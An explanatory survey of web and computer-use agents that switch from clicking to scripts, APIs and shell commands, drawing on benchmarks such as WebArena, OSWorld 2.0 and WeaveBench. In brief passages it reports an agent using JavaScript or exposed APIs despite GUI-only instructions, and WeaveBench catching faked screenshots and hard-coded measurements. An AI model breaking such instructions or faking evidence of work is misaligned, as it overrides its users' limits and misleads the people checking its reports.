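# Web agents that switch from clicking to scripts mid-task, and what happens when the scripts fail

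## How a web agent can act on a page

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites, such as booking a trip or changing an account setting, by repeatedly looking at a page and choosing what to do next. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole desktop, which usually includes a browser. Most early agents of both kinds used the buttons, fields and menus of the graphical interface (GUI), as a person does. Many current ones can also write and run code, so partway through a task they may stop clicking and use a script to get the same result. A script can save a lot of work, but it can also go wrong in ways that the screen does not show.

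### The loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of web agents, formally defines how such an agent works. At each step $t$, the model produces an action $a_t$ based on the user's request, the current observation $o_t$, and the history of its observations and actions. The action moves the website from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation, $o_{t+1}$.

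The state includes every record in the site's database, while the observation covers roughly one page. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the desktop counterpart of WebArena, therefore treats the task as a "partially observable" decision process. Anything the current screen leaves out, such as stored records or unsaved changes, is hidden state. In OSWorld, the loop ends when the agent issues a DONE or FAIL action or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments).

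The model does not control the browser directly. Software called the harness supplies the model's tools, runs the actions it outputs and passes back the results. In OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model replies to a task with a list of actions, such as a click at certain coordinates followed by some typing. The harness runs them in order, takes a fresh screenshot and sends it back, repeating this until the model returns no more actions. A later edition of the guide warns that the status "completed" on a call means the model has finished writing the call, not that the harness has run it.

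Web agents observe pages in a few standard forms. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. The document object model, or DOM, is the browser's structured version of the page, with every heading, field and button as an element nested inside others. The accessibility tree is a smaller version of the DOM that keeps the relevant elements and gives each one's role (such as a link), text and a few properties. WebArena can also number the elements, so an agent that sees "Add to Cart" next to the number 1582 can ask to click 1582 instead of guessing coordinates.

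An agent's view of a page can be incomplete. A tree of the page's elements may lack content that has not loaded yet. A screenshot stops at the edge of the window and can also miss things inside it. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws and that never appear in the browser's own screenshot. The model then seems to be failing at the task when it cannot see the menu. In such cases, Anthropic recommends using the keyboard, JavaScript or a direct edit of the DOM instead of clicking.

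### Five routes to an approved claim

In an invented example, an agent must approve 40 pending expense claims on a company's web portal. For each one, it must open the claim, press Approve, and confirm in a dialog box, so the whole task takes 120 GUI actions. After clicking through the first few claims, the agent notices that the steps are the same each time and considers writing a script for the rest.

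(There is a real relative of this task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop workflows, includes one in which the agent submits a reimbursement claim through an old portal. It has to trace the order through email and bank records, and a new message arrives midway and changes the task. The invented version is much duller, which is what makes a script tempting.)

If the agent keeps clicking, the page handles its clicks as it would a person's. Clicking Approve runs the code that the site's developers attached to the button. That code might check that the claim has a receipt, and it opens the confirmation dialog. The browser sends a request to the server only after the agent confirms, and the server then applies its own checks. The agent gets a new screenshot or tree after each action or short batch of actions, so it can read an error banner if one appears, but it learns only what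 the page displays.

JavaScript is the language that web pages run on, and an agent with the right tool can run its own JavaScript inside the open page, under the user's login. The agent gets back the value that the code returns, or an error if the code crashes, but no picture of the page unless it asks for one. How much of the site's own logic runs depends on the code the agent writes. MDN's *HTMLFormElement*, a reference page for web developers, describes two methods for sending a form. With `submit()`, the browser skips its validation of the fields and raises no "submit" event, so any code that the developers tied to that event never runs. With `requestSubmit()`, the browser validates the fields and raises the event, just as it would after a click on the submit button. A script that only rewrites a claim's label from "Pending" to "Approved" changes the text in one browser window but does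 not update the claim on the server.

The agent can also bypass the page and send a request to the site's API (application programming interface), a set of addresses on the server meant for programs. The reply is a status code and, usually, structured data. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows a request to GitLab, a site where programmers store code, for the saved changes to one project. The reply lists each change with its date, message and author, in a form that a program can count. None of the page's code runs during such a request. For the expense claims, the dialog would never open, and a rule about receipts that existed only in the page would have no effect, so only the server's own checks would apply.

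An agent can use an API only if one exists, though. Among the WebArena sites, Song and colleagues counted 988 API addresses for GitLab but only 31, all undocumented, for the imitation of Reddit, and the shopping site had no call for adding an item to a wish list. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that public APIs often cover search and lookup, while the steps that finish a job, such as cancelling a subscription, stay in the web pages and depend on the user's signed-in session. A page's buttons often call internal addresses that the site's owner never published, and Song and colleagues found some undocumented calls by reading the sites' code. An agent could likewise find the address behind the expense portal's Approve button and call it 40 times.

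A script that drives a browser is closer to clicking. Libraries such as Playwright let a program find a button and press it, and the page's own code then runs as usual. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists what the library checks before a click: exactly one element matches the description, and it is visible, enabled, no longer moving and not covered by something else. If these checks do not pass in time, the script gets a timeout error. A script of this kind would have to handle the portal's confirmation dialog 40 times.

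An agent that runs a script doesn't look at the page between actions. It sees only what the script prints, perhaps not until after the last action. Jiang and colleagues print the code of one such script, which fills in a Google Maps route and returns the travel time, the distance and the road. All three values start as "N/A", and if the script finds no directions on the page, it returns them unchanged without raising an error. The caller then has to notice the problem. If it doesn't, the result is a silent failure, an action that reports success or reports nothing even though it didn't achieve the intended result.

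Finally, the agent can type commands into the operating system's shell or edit files directly. It gets back text and an exit code, which by convention is zero for success. On a desktop this can replace an entire application, since a program can change a spreadsheet file without opening the spreadsheet software. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent clicking tools and a shell in the same virtual machine, whereas the main official test runs on OSWorld 2.0 typically use GUI actions alone. On a website, however, the expense claims sit in a database on someone else's server, so a shell command can reach them only by sending a web request, which is the same as the API route.

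These routes can't be ranked from worst to best feedback because they show different things. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the graphical and code sides as complementary: the interface exposes layout, dialogs and other things that exist only while they are on the screen, and code exposes files, settings, logs and whether a service is running. For example, an API reply can confirm that claim 17 is approved in the database, but it will not include the notice at the top of the page for staff to hold all travel claims until Monday.

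### What counts as a switch

A switch is a change from GUI actions to programmatic actions, or back, within one task. Programmatic actions are taken through code: API calls, JavaScript in the page, scripts, shell commands and direct file edits. A scripted shortcut is a programmatic action that replaces steps the agent could have taken, or was expected to take, in the interface, whether or not doing so is cheating.

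The line between GUI actions and scripts is less clear than the definition suggests, because clicks can be code too. In OSWorld every mouse action is a line of Python, and Xie and colleagues note that an agent can put such lines inside a loop. OpenAI now recommends code execution for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes short programs to operate the browser or desktop and may write code at every step. A more useful test is how much happens before the model sees the result. By this test, a single click is a GUI action even when it is written as code, and a loop over 40 claims is a script. A short list of clicks that the harness runs in one go falls between the two. It is still GUI work, but it shares a weakness with scripts. Anthropic warns in its advice on batching that if the first click misses, the rest of the batch still runs, based on a wrong assumption about what is on the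 screen. Researchers who count switches do not necessarily use this test. Li and colleagues count changes between the GUI and a second channel that includes both the command line and code.

Running the same line of code can be the intended method, a choice left to the agent, or a breach of instructions, depending on what the agent's builders and users allowed.

Song and colleagues built one agent that used only APIs and code. Because it never browsed, its results are useful for judging how well APIs work but hardly useful for studying when an agent gives up on a page. At every step, their "hybrid" agent could choose to ask a person for clarification, run Python code (including API calls) or take a browsing action. When an agent like this switches from browsing to code, that is evidence of which it prefers when both are allowed.

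An agent told to stay in the interface breaks that instruction if it switches to scripts or APIs, even if it completes the task correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model frequently got around broken web interfaces by running JavaScript or using APIs that were exposed by mistake, despite instructions to use only the GUI.

The invented expense agent has a code tool and no instruction about whether to use it, so it belongs with the hybrid agent. Nobody has forbidden the script, but whoever put a confirmation dialog on every claim may have wanted someone to look at each one.

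### How benchmarks keep score

Most of the evidence about these agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. A task might be to find out when the user last bought shampoo, or to delete a particular customer's reviews. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and Thunderbird, though many of the tasks need little use of the GUI. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24% of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition from July 2025, Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5%. Scores this high led to a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and the best agent in the launch paper fully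 completed 20.6% of them.

These benchmarks mainly score the final state, which a program checks after the agent stops. In WebArena, the program may compare the agent's answer with a stored one or check the site's database for an order. In OSWorld, it may fetch the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Zhou and colleagues chose this method over comparing the agent's clicks with a reference sequence because most tasks have several valid solutions. For the expense portal, a final-state check would query the database to see whether all 40 claims are approved, and it would give the same score whether the agent used 120 clicks or one loop.

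Such a check can miss errors in anything it doesn't inspect. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

The alternative is to score the trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed, reasoned and did. WeaveBench does this for 114 tasks that each require both GUI work and code. An AI agent judges each run by examining its files, screenshots, logs and actions, then grades both the result and the process. The final score is the lower of the two grades. If the judge finds strong evidence of one of nine kinds of trickery, such as a faked screenshot or a hard-coded measurement, the run scores zero. Li and colleagues call these tricks "shortcuts", a term that covers fabrication and rule-breaking but not the use of code. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the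 tasks when they graded outcomes alone, and 33.3% under the full audit.

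## How often agents turn from clicking to code

Final-state scores don't show whether an agent clicked or ran a script, so measuring how often agents use code requires reading their trajectories. The few teams that have done this counted different things (tasks, single actions, steps in a workflow, or changes of tool), so most of their percentages aren't comparable.

### Strategies on OSWorld 2.0

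The most detailed count is in *OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026. Of its 108 tasks, 62 require a browser, often to reach one of the benchmark's 31 self-hosted websites, which include imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank. The rest of the work happens in desktop programs, from LibreOffice to the mechanical design program FreeCAD. About 65% of the tasks need two or more applications or sites, so a task that requires a browser may also involve work outside it.

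Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and a task counts toward the headline score only if the agent passes all of them within 500 steps. The test covered seven model families, but the detailed strategy labels cover four models, with one run per task: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3. All four worked from screenshots. In the published examples, an agent runs code by opening a terminal window or a program's own console and typing into it.

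One of these examples is a 493-step run of the reimbursement task. The agent gathered its evidence in the browser, then at step 274 ran a Python script in the terminal to build three Word documents containing screenshots of that evidence. By step 290 it was back in the browser, filling in the claim form. The agent used code during a browser task, but the script replaced work in a word processor and didn't interact with the expense site.

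To classify the runs, the benchmark's team had GPT-5.5 apply written definitions to a structured report on each run, and people then checked the labels. (GPT-5.5 therefore labelled its own runs along with the others'.) A run could get any number of behaviour labels. The one for code covers meaningful use of shell commands, scripts, APIs, page internals or direct file edits, and a single incidental command was not enough to earn it. Each run also got exactly one "primary mode", the strategy that best explains how the agent went about the task. These are the counts in *OSWorld 2.0*, out of 108 runs per model:

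| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour labels (can overlap)** | | | | |
| Meaningful use of code, APIs or files | 103 | 82 | 94 | 96 |
| Human-style use of the GUI | 29 | 87 | 75 | 73 |
| Material mix of GUI and code | 47 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| **Primary mode (one per run)** | | | | |
| Code, APIs or files | 77 | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| GUI | 5 | 29 | 15 | 12 |
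| Hybrid | 22 | 51 | 67 | 36 |
| Churn (retries and changes of plan) | 3 | 13 | 8 | 46 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code in 103 of the 108 tasks, though it may also have clicked in those tasks and did not necessarily complete them. All four models used code in at least three quarters of their runs, so some use of code is normal on long desktop work. Code was the primary mode in fewer runs, 77 for GPT-5.5 and 14 to 18 for each of the other three models.

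The row for a material mix of GUI and code is the closest thing to a count of switches, because an agent in a run with that label must have changed from one to the other at least once. By this measure, at least 44% of GPT-5.5's runs and at least 69% of Opus 4.7's include a switch. GPT-5.5 uses code the most but has the fewest mixed runs. Perhaps it often turns to code near the start and stays there, but the labels can't confirm this.

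The labels are also slightly imprecise. GPT-5.5 has 47 mixed runs but only 29 with human-style use of the GUI, so in at least 18 runs the agent mixed clicking with code but didn't click enough, or in the right way, to resemble a person.

### Two versions of one figure

The body of *OSWorld 2.0* gives a different number for GPT-5.5's reliance on code, 78%, and describes it in two ways. In the text, it is the share of the model's "budget" that went to code, API or file operations. In the caption of the matching chart, it is a share of strategy modes across the tasks. These measures can differ, because an agent could spend most of its steps on code in a few very long tasks and click through all the others.

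The annotation rules in the paper's appendix assign one primary mode to each run and include no measure of budget by strategy, so a share of strategy modes has to be a share of tasks. The appendix counts 77 of 108 tasks for GPT-5.5 (71.3%), but this does not settle the correct figure.

The mismatch is worse for Claude Opus 4.7. In the body of the paper, its effort is split evenly, at about 37% code and 37% GUI. In the appendix, its primary mode is code in 13.9% of runs, GUI in 26.9% and hybrid in 47.2%. Dividing the hybrid runs equally between code and GUI gives 37.5% code and 50.5% GUI, which still doesn't reproduce the even split. MiniMax M3's churn is 24% in the chart and 42.6% in the appendix.

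The scores also differ between the text and the appendix. In the text, GPT-5.5 scores zero on 19% of tasks, but in the appendix only 6 of 108 runs show neither success nor partial progress. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs or rounds of annotation. The appendix counts are safer to use because they come with definitions and add up to 108. By those counts, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in about seven tasks out of ten, while Opus 4.7 mostly mixed code with GUI actions, leaning towards the GUI.

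### Clicks and commands

*OSWorld 2.0* also breaks down individual actions by type. Clicks made up 27.4% of them and terminal commands 24.7%, followed by keyboard shortcuts at 14.0% and waiting at 13.9%. These figures combine the models, so any one model's mix may differ.

When an agent's actions are split evenly between clicks and commands, the commands may do most of the work, because one command can do the work of a hundred clicks. Suppose the agent with 40 expense claims approves the first four in the GUI, at three actions each, and then runs one script for the other 36. Of its 13 actions, 12 (92%) were in the GUI, but the script approved 90% of the claims.

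Counting calls by tool name can also understate how much GUI work an agent does. On WeaveBench, Li and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's 10,873 tool calls by what each one did. The model had a screenshot tool, but it took screenshots through the shell 2.2 times as often as it used that tool. It also sent mouse, keyboard and window commands through the shell another 521 times. GUI work made up 33.9% of its calls when counted by tool name, and 62.9% after Li and colleagues reassigned the shell calls that operated the interface.

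A log of tool names can show an agent leaving the GUI when it has only taken a screenshot by another route. On OSWorld 2.0, the reverse can happen when an agent types a script into a terminal window, because it is using the keyboard and its tool calls would look like GUI work throughout. The annotators avoided this by labelling what the calls meant rather than counting them.

### The same jobs, done by people

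None of this shows whether agents use code more than people would. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people and agents on the same 16 tasks. The researchers used a US government database to select 287 occupations involving computer work that software agents might help with. From the requirements of those jobs, they identified five broad skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills cover 71.9% of the daily work in those occupations. The tasks exercise the skills in realistic settings, such as checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a company's landing page.

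Three qualified freelancers were hired for each task and could use any software they liked while their screens, clicks and keystrokes were recorded. This produced 48 human trajectories. Four agents did the same tasks, producing another 64. They were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4. All four could click and type in an interface as well as run commands.

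Raw recordings of this kind are hard to compare. Human runs averaged 981 actions even after clean-up and agent runs about 34, partly because an agent can enter an entire file in one action. Wang and colleagues therefore turned each recording into a workflow, a list of steps with a goal for each. Their software cut a recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged the pieces that belonged together and described them. The researchers then paired the steps of one workflow with those of another, correcting the matches by hand.

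People and agents shared 83.0% of their top-level steps, nearly always in the same order, because someone analysing and presenting data will clean it first and make the slides last. But people used Excel, PowerPoint and the design program Figma, while agents wrote programs. The agents' "program-use rate" was 93.8%, which would fit 60 of the 64 agent runs or 15 of the 16 tasks. They wrote programs even for visual work. To design the landing page, one OpenHands agent drew it with a Python image library and the other wrote HTML.

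Wang and colleagues then compared the workflows in finer steps, such as running a script or formatting a column. Agents' steps matched those of people who used programs 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the method, since two workers with the same tool are bound to match more often at this level of detail. The comparison confirms that agents work like people who program, but it isn't separate evidence of how strongly agents prefer code. Some of the human programming may also have been done by AI, since 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools.

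These findings may carry over only partly to web agents. Most of the tasks end in a file, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a logo, which an agent can write without opening an application. An agent that produces a slide deck in Python from its first action has chosen code over the GUI, but it hasn't switched mid-task. Writing a local file also can't complete a web task such as approving an expense claim. The models are also old by now. Still, all four agents, including two sold for general use, tended to use code, even well outside software engineering.

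### Counting the switches

A few benchmarks count how often agents switch. In the best runs on WeaveBench, Li and colleagues found a median of 16 switches per task between the GUI and the command line and a median of 76 tool calls, or roughly one switch for every five calls. Every WeaveBench task requires both, though, so the number reflects how the tasks work at least as much as what agents prefer.

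*RecreationWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, also counted switches on WeaveBench and found 1.56 per 100 calls. With a median of 178 calls per run, that is about three switches per run, compared with 16 for Li and colleagues. The runs used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may explain some of the gap, but the counting rule probably explains more. *RecreationWorld* counted only changes between operating the GUI and explicitly editing a file, so a shell command that reads a log or restarts a service doesn't count as a switch.

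*RecreationWorld* has its own benchmark of 250 tasks, in which an agent gets a running application or website and must build a working copy. The 50 web tasks are one of the few sources of data on when agents write code on the web. Across all platforms, agents made 9.08 switches per 100 calls. Writing, building or running code took up 9.3% to 20.7% of calls early in a run, depending on the model, and 26.6% to 38.5% near the end. GUI calls remained common to the end. Halfway through a web task, Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max had typically written 19.9% of its final amount of code, while the other three models analyzed had written 61.3% to 86.0%.

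The curves show when agents wrote code, but the task asked them to deliver code, so this isn't evidence of when agents turn to scripts as a shortcut. They are also averages over many runs, and as the Alibaba team points out, such averages don't show whether any single agent went back and forth. If half the agents coded early and half coded late, the average would look like steady mixing.

### When the switch comes

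A strategy share doesn't show whether an agent switched between clicking and code, in which direction, or why. In one run of the expense task, the agent writes a script immediately and never presses Approve. In another, it clicks through 20 claims, sees the pattern and scripts the rest. In a third, it starts with a script, gets an error on claim 12 and finishes by hand. All three count as meaningful use of code, and the first two could easily have the same primary mode. But the first agent preferred code from the start, the second switched to code to save effort, and the third switched from code to clicking after an error.

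An agent may use code often partly because of an unintended effect of its training, whether or not code suits the task. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop agent that chooses at each step between a GUI action and a piece of Python or shell code. Early in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, the share of code actions rose steadily while the agent's performance got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scripts containing far more text than clicks, which gave steps with code more influence on each training update. They changed the method to weight every step equally.

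A published log makes it easy to see when an agent switched to code. Besides the reimbursement run, *OSWorld 2.0* describes a 202-step attempt to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD. The agent studied the drawing, and by step 76 it had decided to write Python in the program's console instead of using the modelling menus. But the benchmark's team picked these two runs to illustrate long tasks, so they don't show how often agents switch.

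No published study appears to record systematically, for web-only tasks, the step at which each switch happened, its direction and what came just before it. The strategy counts in *OSWorld 2.0* cover all 108 tasks together and don't separate the 62 that require a browser. The best recent candidate is *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications. Some of its agents had only browser actions, so they couldn't switch. The others were coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which operated the browser through Playwright. But the main results reported are success rates and costs, which can't show whether any code came before or after the clicks.

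*OSWorld 2.0* is releasing its agents' trajectories along with the tasks, so someone could count every switch from clicking to code in the browser tasks.

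## Why agents prefer code, and what it gains them

Logs show when an agent used code but seldom why. People who build and study these agents usually give one of four reasons: code takes fewer steps, language models write code better than they find things on a screen, benchmarks score only the final state, or the harness makes code tools easily available. Experiments can measure what an agent gains from code, but whether those gains explain its preference depends on how developers trained the model, and most claims about that training are inferences.

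### Saving steps

Agents sometimes give this reason themselves. In one WeaveBench run that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.7 had to make a Linux desktop comply with a policy covering 12 settings. It changed one in a graphical editor, decided that a batch of shell commands would be faster, and changed the rest that way. *HybridCUA* (2026) makes the same point about desktop agents in general, which can need a long series of clicks to edit files or repeat an operation when a short program would do.

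Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on the older OSWorld tasks twice, once as a vision agent with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and once as a command-line agent that never saw the screen. When the command-line agent needed the browser, it controlled it through an automation interface. An AI judge scored both agents, and people checked its verdicts. The two had similar pass rates, 79.1% for the command-line agent and 77.3% for the vision agent, but the command-line agent averaged 14.3 model calls per task, against 29.0 turns for the vision agent.

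Most of that saving came from tasks outside the browser. On spreadsheet tasks, the screen-blind agent took 9.8 calls and the vision agent 30.3 turns. On Chrome tasks the figures were 24.2 and 28.2, a saving of only 14%.

An early study of web tasks found that using APIs and code saved almost no steps. In October 2024, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on WebArena with up to three sets of tools. The agent that used only APIs and code averaged 7.8 steps per task, compared with 8.4 for the agent that only browsed and 8.5 for the hybrid. Tasks that an API could solve took only 2.1 API calls on average. The API agent spent most of its other steps looking up documentation, fixing its own errors and checking its output. It also cost about $1.20 per task, compared with about $0.10 for the browsing agent, because its prompt had to describe the available API endpoints.

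With newer models, code has become cheaper than clicking. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 729 tasks in GitLab, ERPNext and ServiceNow, whose maker employs the researchers. Each model worked once through a browser and once through a terminal, where it called the platform's API. The browser agents cost 2.3 to 7.7 times as much per task as the terminal agents. The terminal agents had no documentation, so they had to rely on prior knowledge of the platforms and trial and error, but their prompts were also much shorter than those of 2024.

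Code can also save time. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task on the command line and 622 seconds in the GUI, although it passed more tasks in the GUI. Agents may also use more code when tasks are longer. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line actions made up 40.7% of the total on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks.

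### Skill at code and skill at clicking

In 2024 code had a clear advantage in success rates too. Song and colleagues' browsing agent solved 14.8% of the WebArena tasks, their API agent 29.2% and their hybrid 38.9%. They also sorted the hybrid agent's runs by the kinds of action it had chosen:

| Actions the hybrid agent used | Share of tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing and API calls | 77.7% | 42.0% |
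| API calls only | 8.0% | 40.0% |
| Browsing only | 14.3% | 25.0% |

The agent itself chose which tasks to handle by browsing alone, and those tasks differed from the others, so it might not have solved more of them by calling an API. In a breakdown by website, which has slightly different totals, 72 of the 98 browsing-only tasks came from the shopping site. The agent did badly there with either approach, solving 23.6% of the shopping tasks when it only browsed and 27.7% when it mixed browsing with API calls.

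The agent solved 41.2% of all mixed tasks but only 23.5% of browsing-only tasks. If it had solved the browsing-only tasks at the same rate as mixed tasks on the same sites, it would have solved about 31% of them, so more than half of the gap comes from which sites the tasks were on. Most of the rest comes from 14 GitLab tasks, of which the agent solved one. In one of the failures, it clicked around for 15 steps without finding the email address of a project's most active contributor, which the API agent found with one call.

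Even tasks on the same site can differ. An agent may stick to browsing because no API call fits the task, or call an API only after browsing fails. The comparison between the three separate agents is better evidence because they attempted the same tasks with the same model and differed mainly in their tools. It shows that API access helped GPT-4o a great deal.

That advantage has since shrunk, and on some sites it has reversed. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the browser and terminal agents had nearly the same overall success rate with three of the four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the browser agent solved 72.2% of tasks and the terminal agent 72.7%. Only with Gemini 3.1 Pro was the gap large, at 68.9% for the browser and 77.5% for the terminal. On GitLab, Song and colleagues' browsing agent had solved 12.8% of tasks and their API agent 43.9%. In Bechard and colleagues'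 tests, the browser agent solved more GitLab tasks than the terminal agent with every model, at 81.4% to 84.6% against 71.3% to 80.2%. Bechard and colleagues adapted the WebArena tasks and changed the scoring, so the two studies' numbers aren't strictly comparable. Their browser agent could also run JavaScript in the page, so some of its successes may not have come from clicking.

Other recent results suggest that clicking is no longer the weak point. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that precise clicking seemed out of reach only two years ago. They gave Gemini Flash models the same operations as either on-screen buttons or text commands. The scores were within four points on all four kinds of task, and the GUI scored higher on two. However, the tasks involved activities such as navigating a 3D building rather than using a website. On WeaveBench,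 Li and colleagues attributed fewer than 4% of 1,735 failed runs to misreading the screen.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) initially found that the best GUI agent passed 59.1% of 440 matched desktop tasks, while the best command-line agent passed 48.2%. The command-line agents used prepared sets of commands for each application, which lacked many of the commands they needed. After the researchers added more commands, the command-line score rose to 69.3%.

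Greater skill at code was a good reason to prefer it in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation of what the strongest models do now. Models might still prefer code because they learned to when clicking was unreliable, but none of these comparisons tests that. Li and colleagues read 39 WeaveBench runs closely and saw agents leave working GUI tools unused. They interpreted this as a sign that the shell and Python felt "more controllable". The clearest evidence from training is the *OS-Helix* run in which the share of code rose while performance fell. Yang and colleagues traced that to how their method weighted long actions, which has nothing to do with skill.

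### Scores that ignore the route

When a benchmark like OSWorld checks only the final state, a script earns the same score as clicking, so an agent has little reason to click. The research group Epoch AI examined 361 OSWorld tasks to see how many need the GUI, and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In some of these the terminal is clearly the intended tool, as when a user wants help force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In a further 30% or so, an agent can replace much of the intended GUI work with terminal commands and Python scripts. In one such task, the agent has to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once it finds out which spreadsheet is open, it can do this with a few lines of Python.

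Epoch AI notes that agents with code tools score considerably higher on OSWorld's official leaderboard than those limited to the GUI. But different teams built those agents, often with different models, so the leaderboard can't show how much of the lead comes from code.

A final-state check can also put code at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues had their judge accept any method that did what the user wanted. It accepted some file edits and browser changes that OSWorld's own checks had rejected because they didn't leave the application in the expected state.

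How much code helps also depends on the kind of output. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) found that coding actions had an advantage over clicking alone on long office tasks with strict grading of the finished files, but warns against generalising this to all computer use. A program can write the file directly, which obviously helps when only the file is graded.

Scores like these may have shaped the models, though Epoch AI's audit describes the test and contains no evidence of what any developer used for training. If a developer rewards an agent only for the final state, training will favour whatever reaches that state most reliably, and for nearly half of OSWorld's tasks that can include a script.

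### The tools on offer

An agent can sometimes write code even when its harness has no code tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling spreadsheets and tables in such a harness, but didn't count how often this happened.

Putting a graphical program in front of an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will click either. In the statistics tasks of *OSWorld-Science* (2026), each run began with a browser open at the sign-in page of SAS, a statistics package, with the login details already saved. The agent used only a shell in 183 of 240 runs, and operated SAS Studio, RStudio or an editor in 26. The agents often explained why they were avoiding the applications, so at least in these runs, they knew about the GUI and chose not to use it.

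*CUAWright* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues studied agents that choose between the GUI and ready-made tools, and found that providing the tools does not ensure that agents use them well. Some ready-made tools also aren't worth choosing. When Bechard and colleagues tested agents that could use only such tools, the agents completed just 33% to 39% of the tasks. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. Having more tools didn't necessarily help. The agents completed 11.5% to 18.5% of the ServiceNow tasks with 83 narrow tools, but at least 55.6% of the ERPNext tasks with seven general ones.

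Even the format in which an agent must write its clicks can change its score by more than 50 points. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 55 OSWorld tasks with two action formats. One had a separate tool for each action and took coordinates in pixels. The other had a single tool for all actions and took coordinates on a fixed grid from 0 to 999. Kimi K3 scored 87.7 out of 100 with separate tools and 32.7 with the single tool, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9 with separate tools and 81.6 with the single tool.

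Many of these failures had nothing to do with seeing the screen. In one task, Qwen3.8 Flash Next had to insert a sound file into a presentation. It wrote each coordinate as a one-item list, but the harness expected a plain number. The harness rejected three attempts without an explanation, and the run ended with a score of zero before the model had clicked anything. When Zhao and colleagues added error messages, the model corrected 98.7% of its invalid responses within the three attempts. A model that seems bad at clicking may therefore only be bad at one format for specifying clicks, and a builder who sees it do better with code could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is bad at clicking itself.

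Zhao and colleagues also tested a third format, in which the model writes Python programs that move the mouse and press keys, without using APIs. This format didn't always reduce the number of decisions per task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 8.8 with it and just over 10 with either of the other formats. Qwen3.5 397B averaged 37.9, compared to 8.3 with separate tools, though its runs with separate tools were short mainly because format errors ended most of them.

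The surrounding software matters on WeaveBench too. Li and colleagues added the same GUI tools to several coding agents and swapped the models between them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model did far better in its own developer's agent, which suggests that it had learned that agent's conventions. The developers probably trained the models in their own agents, but the swap doesn't test that.

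### Tasks that need both

Most benchmarks let an agent finish a task by either route, which makes it hard to tell what the combination adds. Li and colleagues built WeaveBench to rule that out. They accepted a task only if it required both GUI work and code, alternated between the two several times, and involved several applications that depended on each other. They drew the tasks from real requests and problems, such as GitHub issues and forum posts. In one, the agent plays a desktop game until it sees a bug, fixes the source code and plays again to confirm the fix. They then took away one set of tools at a time. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

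| Tools allowed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35.1 | 33.3 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| Command line only | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| GUI only | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

With 114 tasks, Opus 4.7's scores come to two tasks with the GUI alone, four with the command line alone and 40 with both.

Much of this result follows from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that can't take a screenshot will fail a task that requires one. In the GUI-only runs, screenshots also filled the model's context (the text and images it can take in at once) before the task was over. Those runs might have gone better if the harness had discarded old screenshots. The ablation confirms that these tasks need both routes, but it doesn't show how many tasks in ordinary use do.

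The gain is much smaller on benchmarks that weren't built this way. Li and colleagues compared their result with two earlier ones, where adding a second route raised the pass rate by 4.5 points in *MCPWorld* and 3.2 points in *OSWorld-MCP*.

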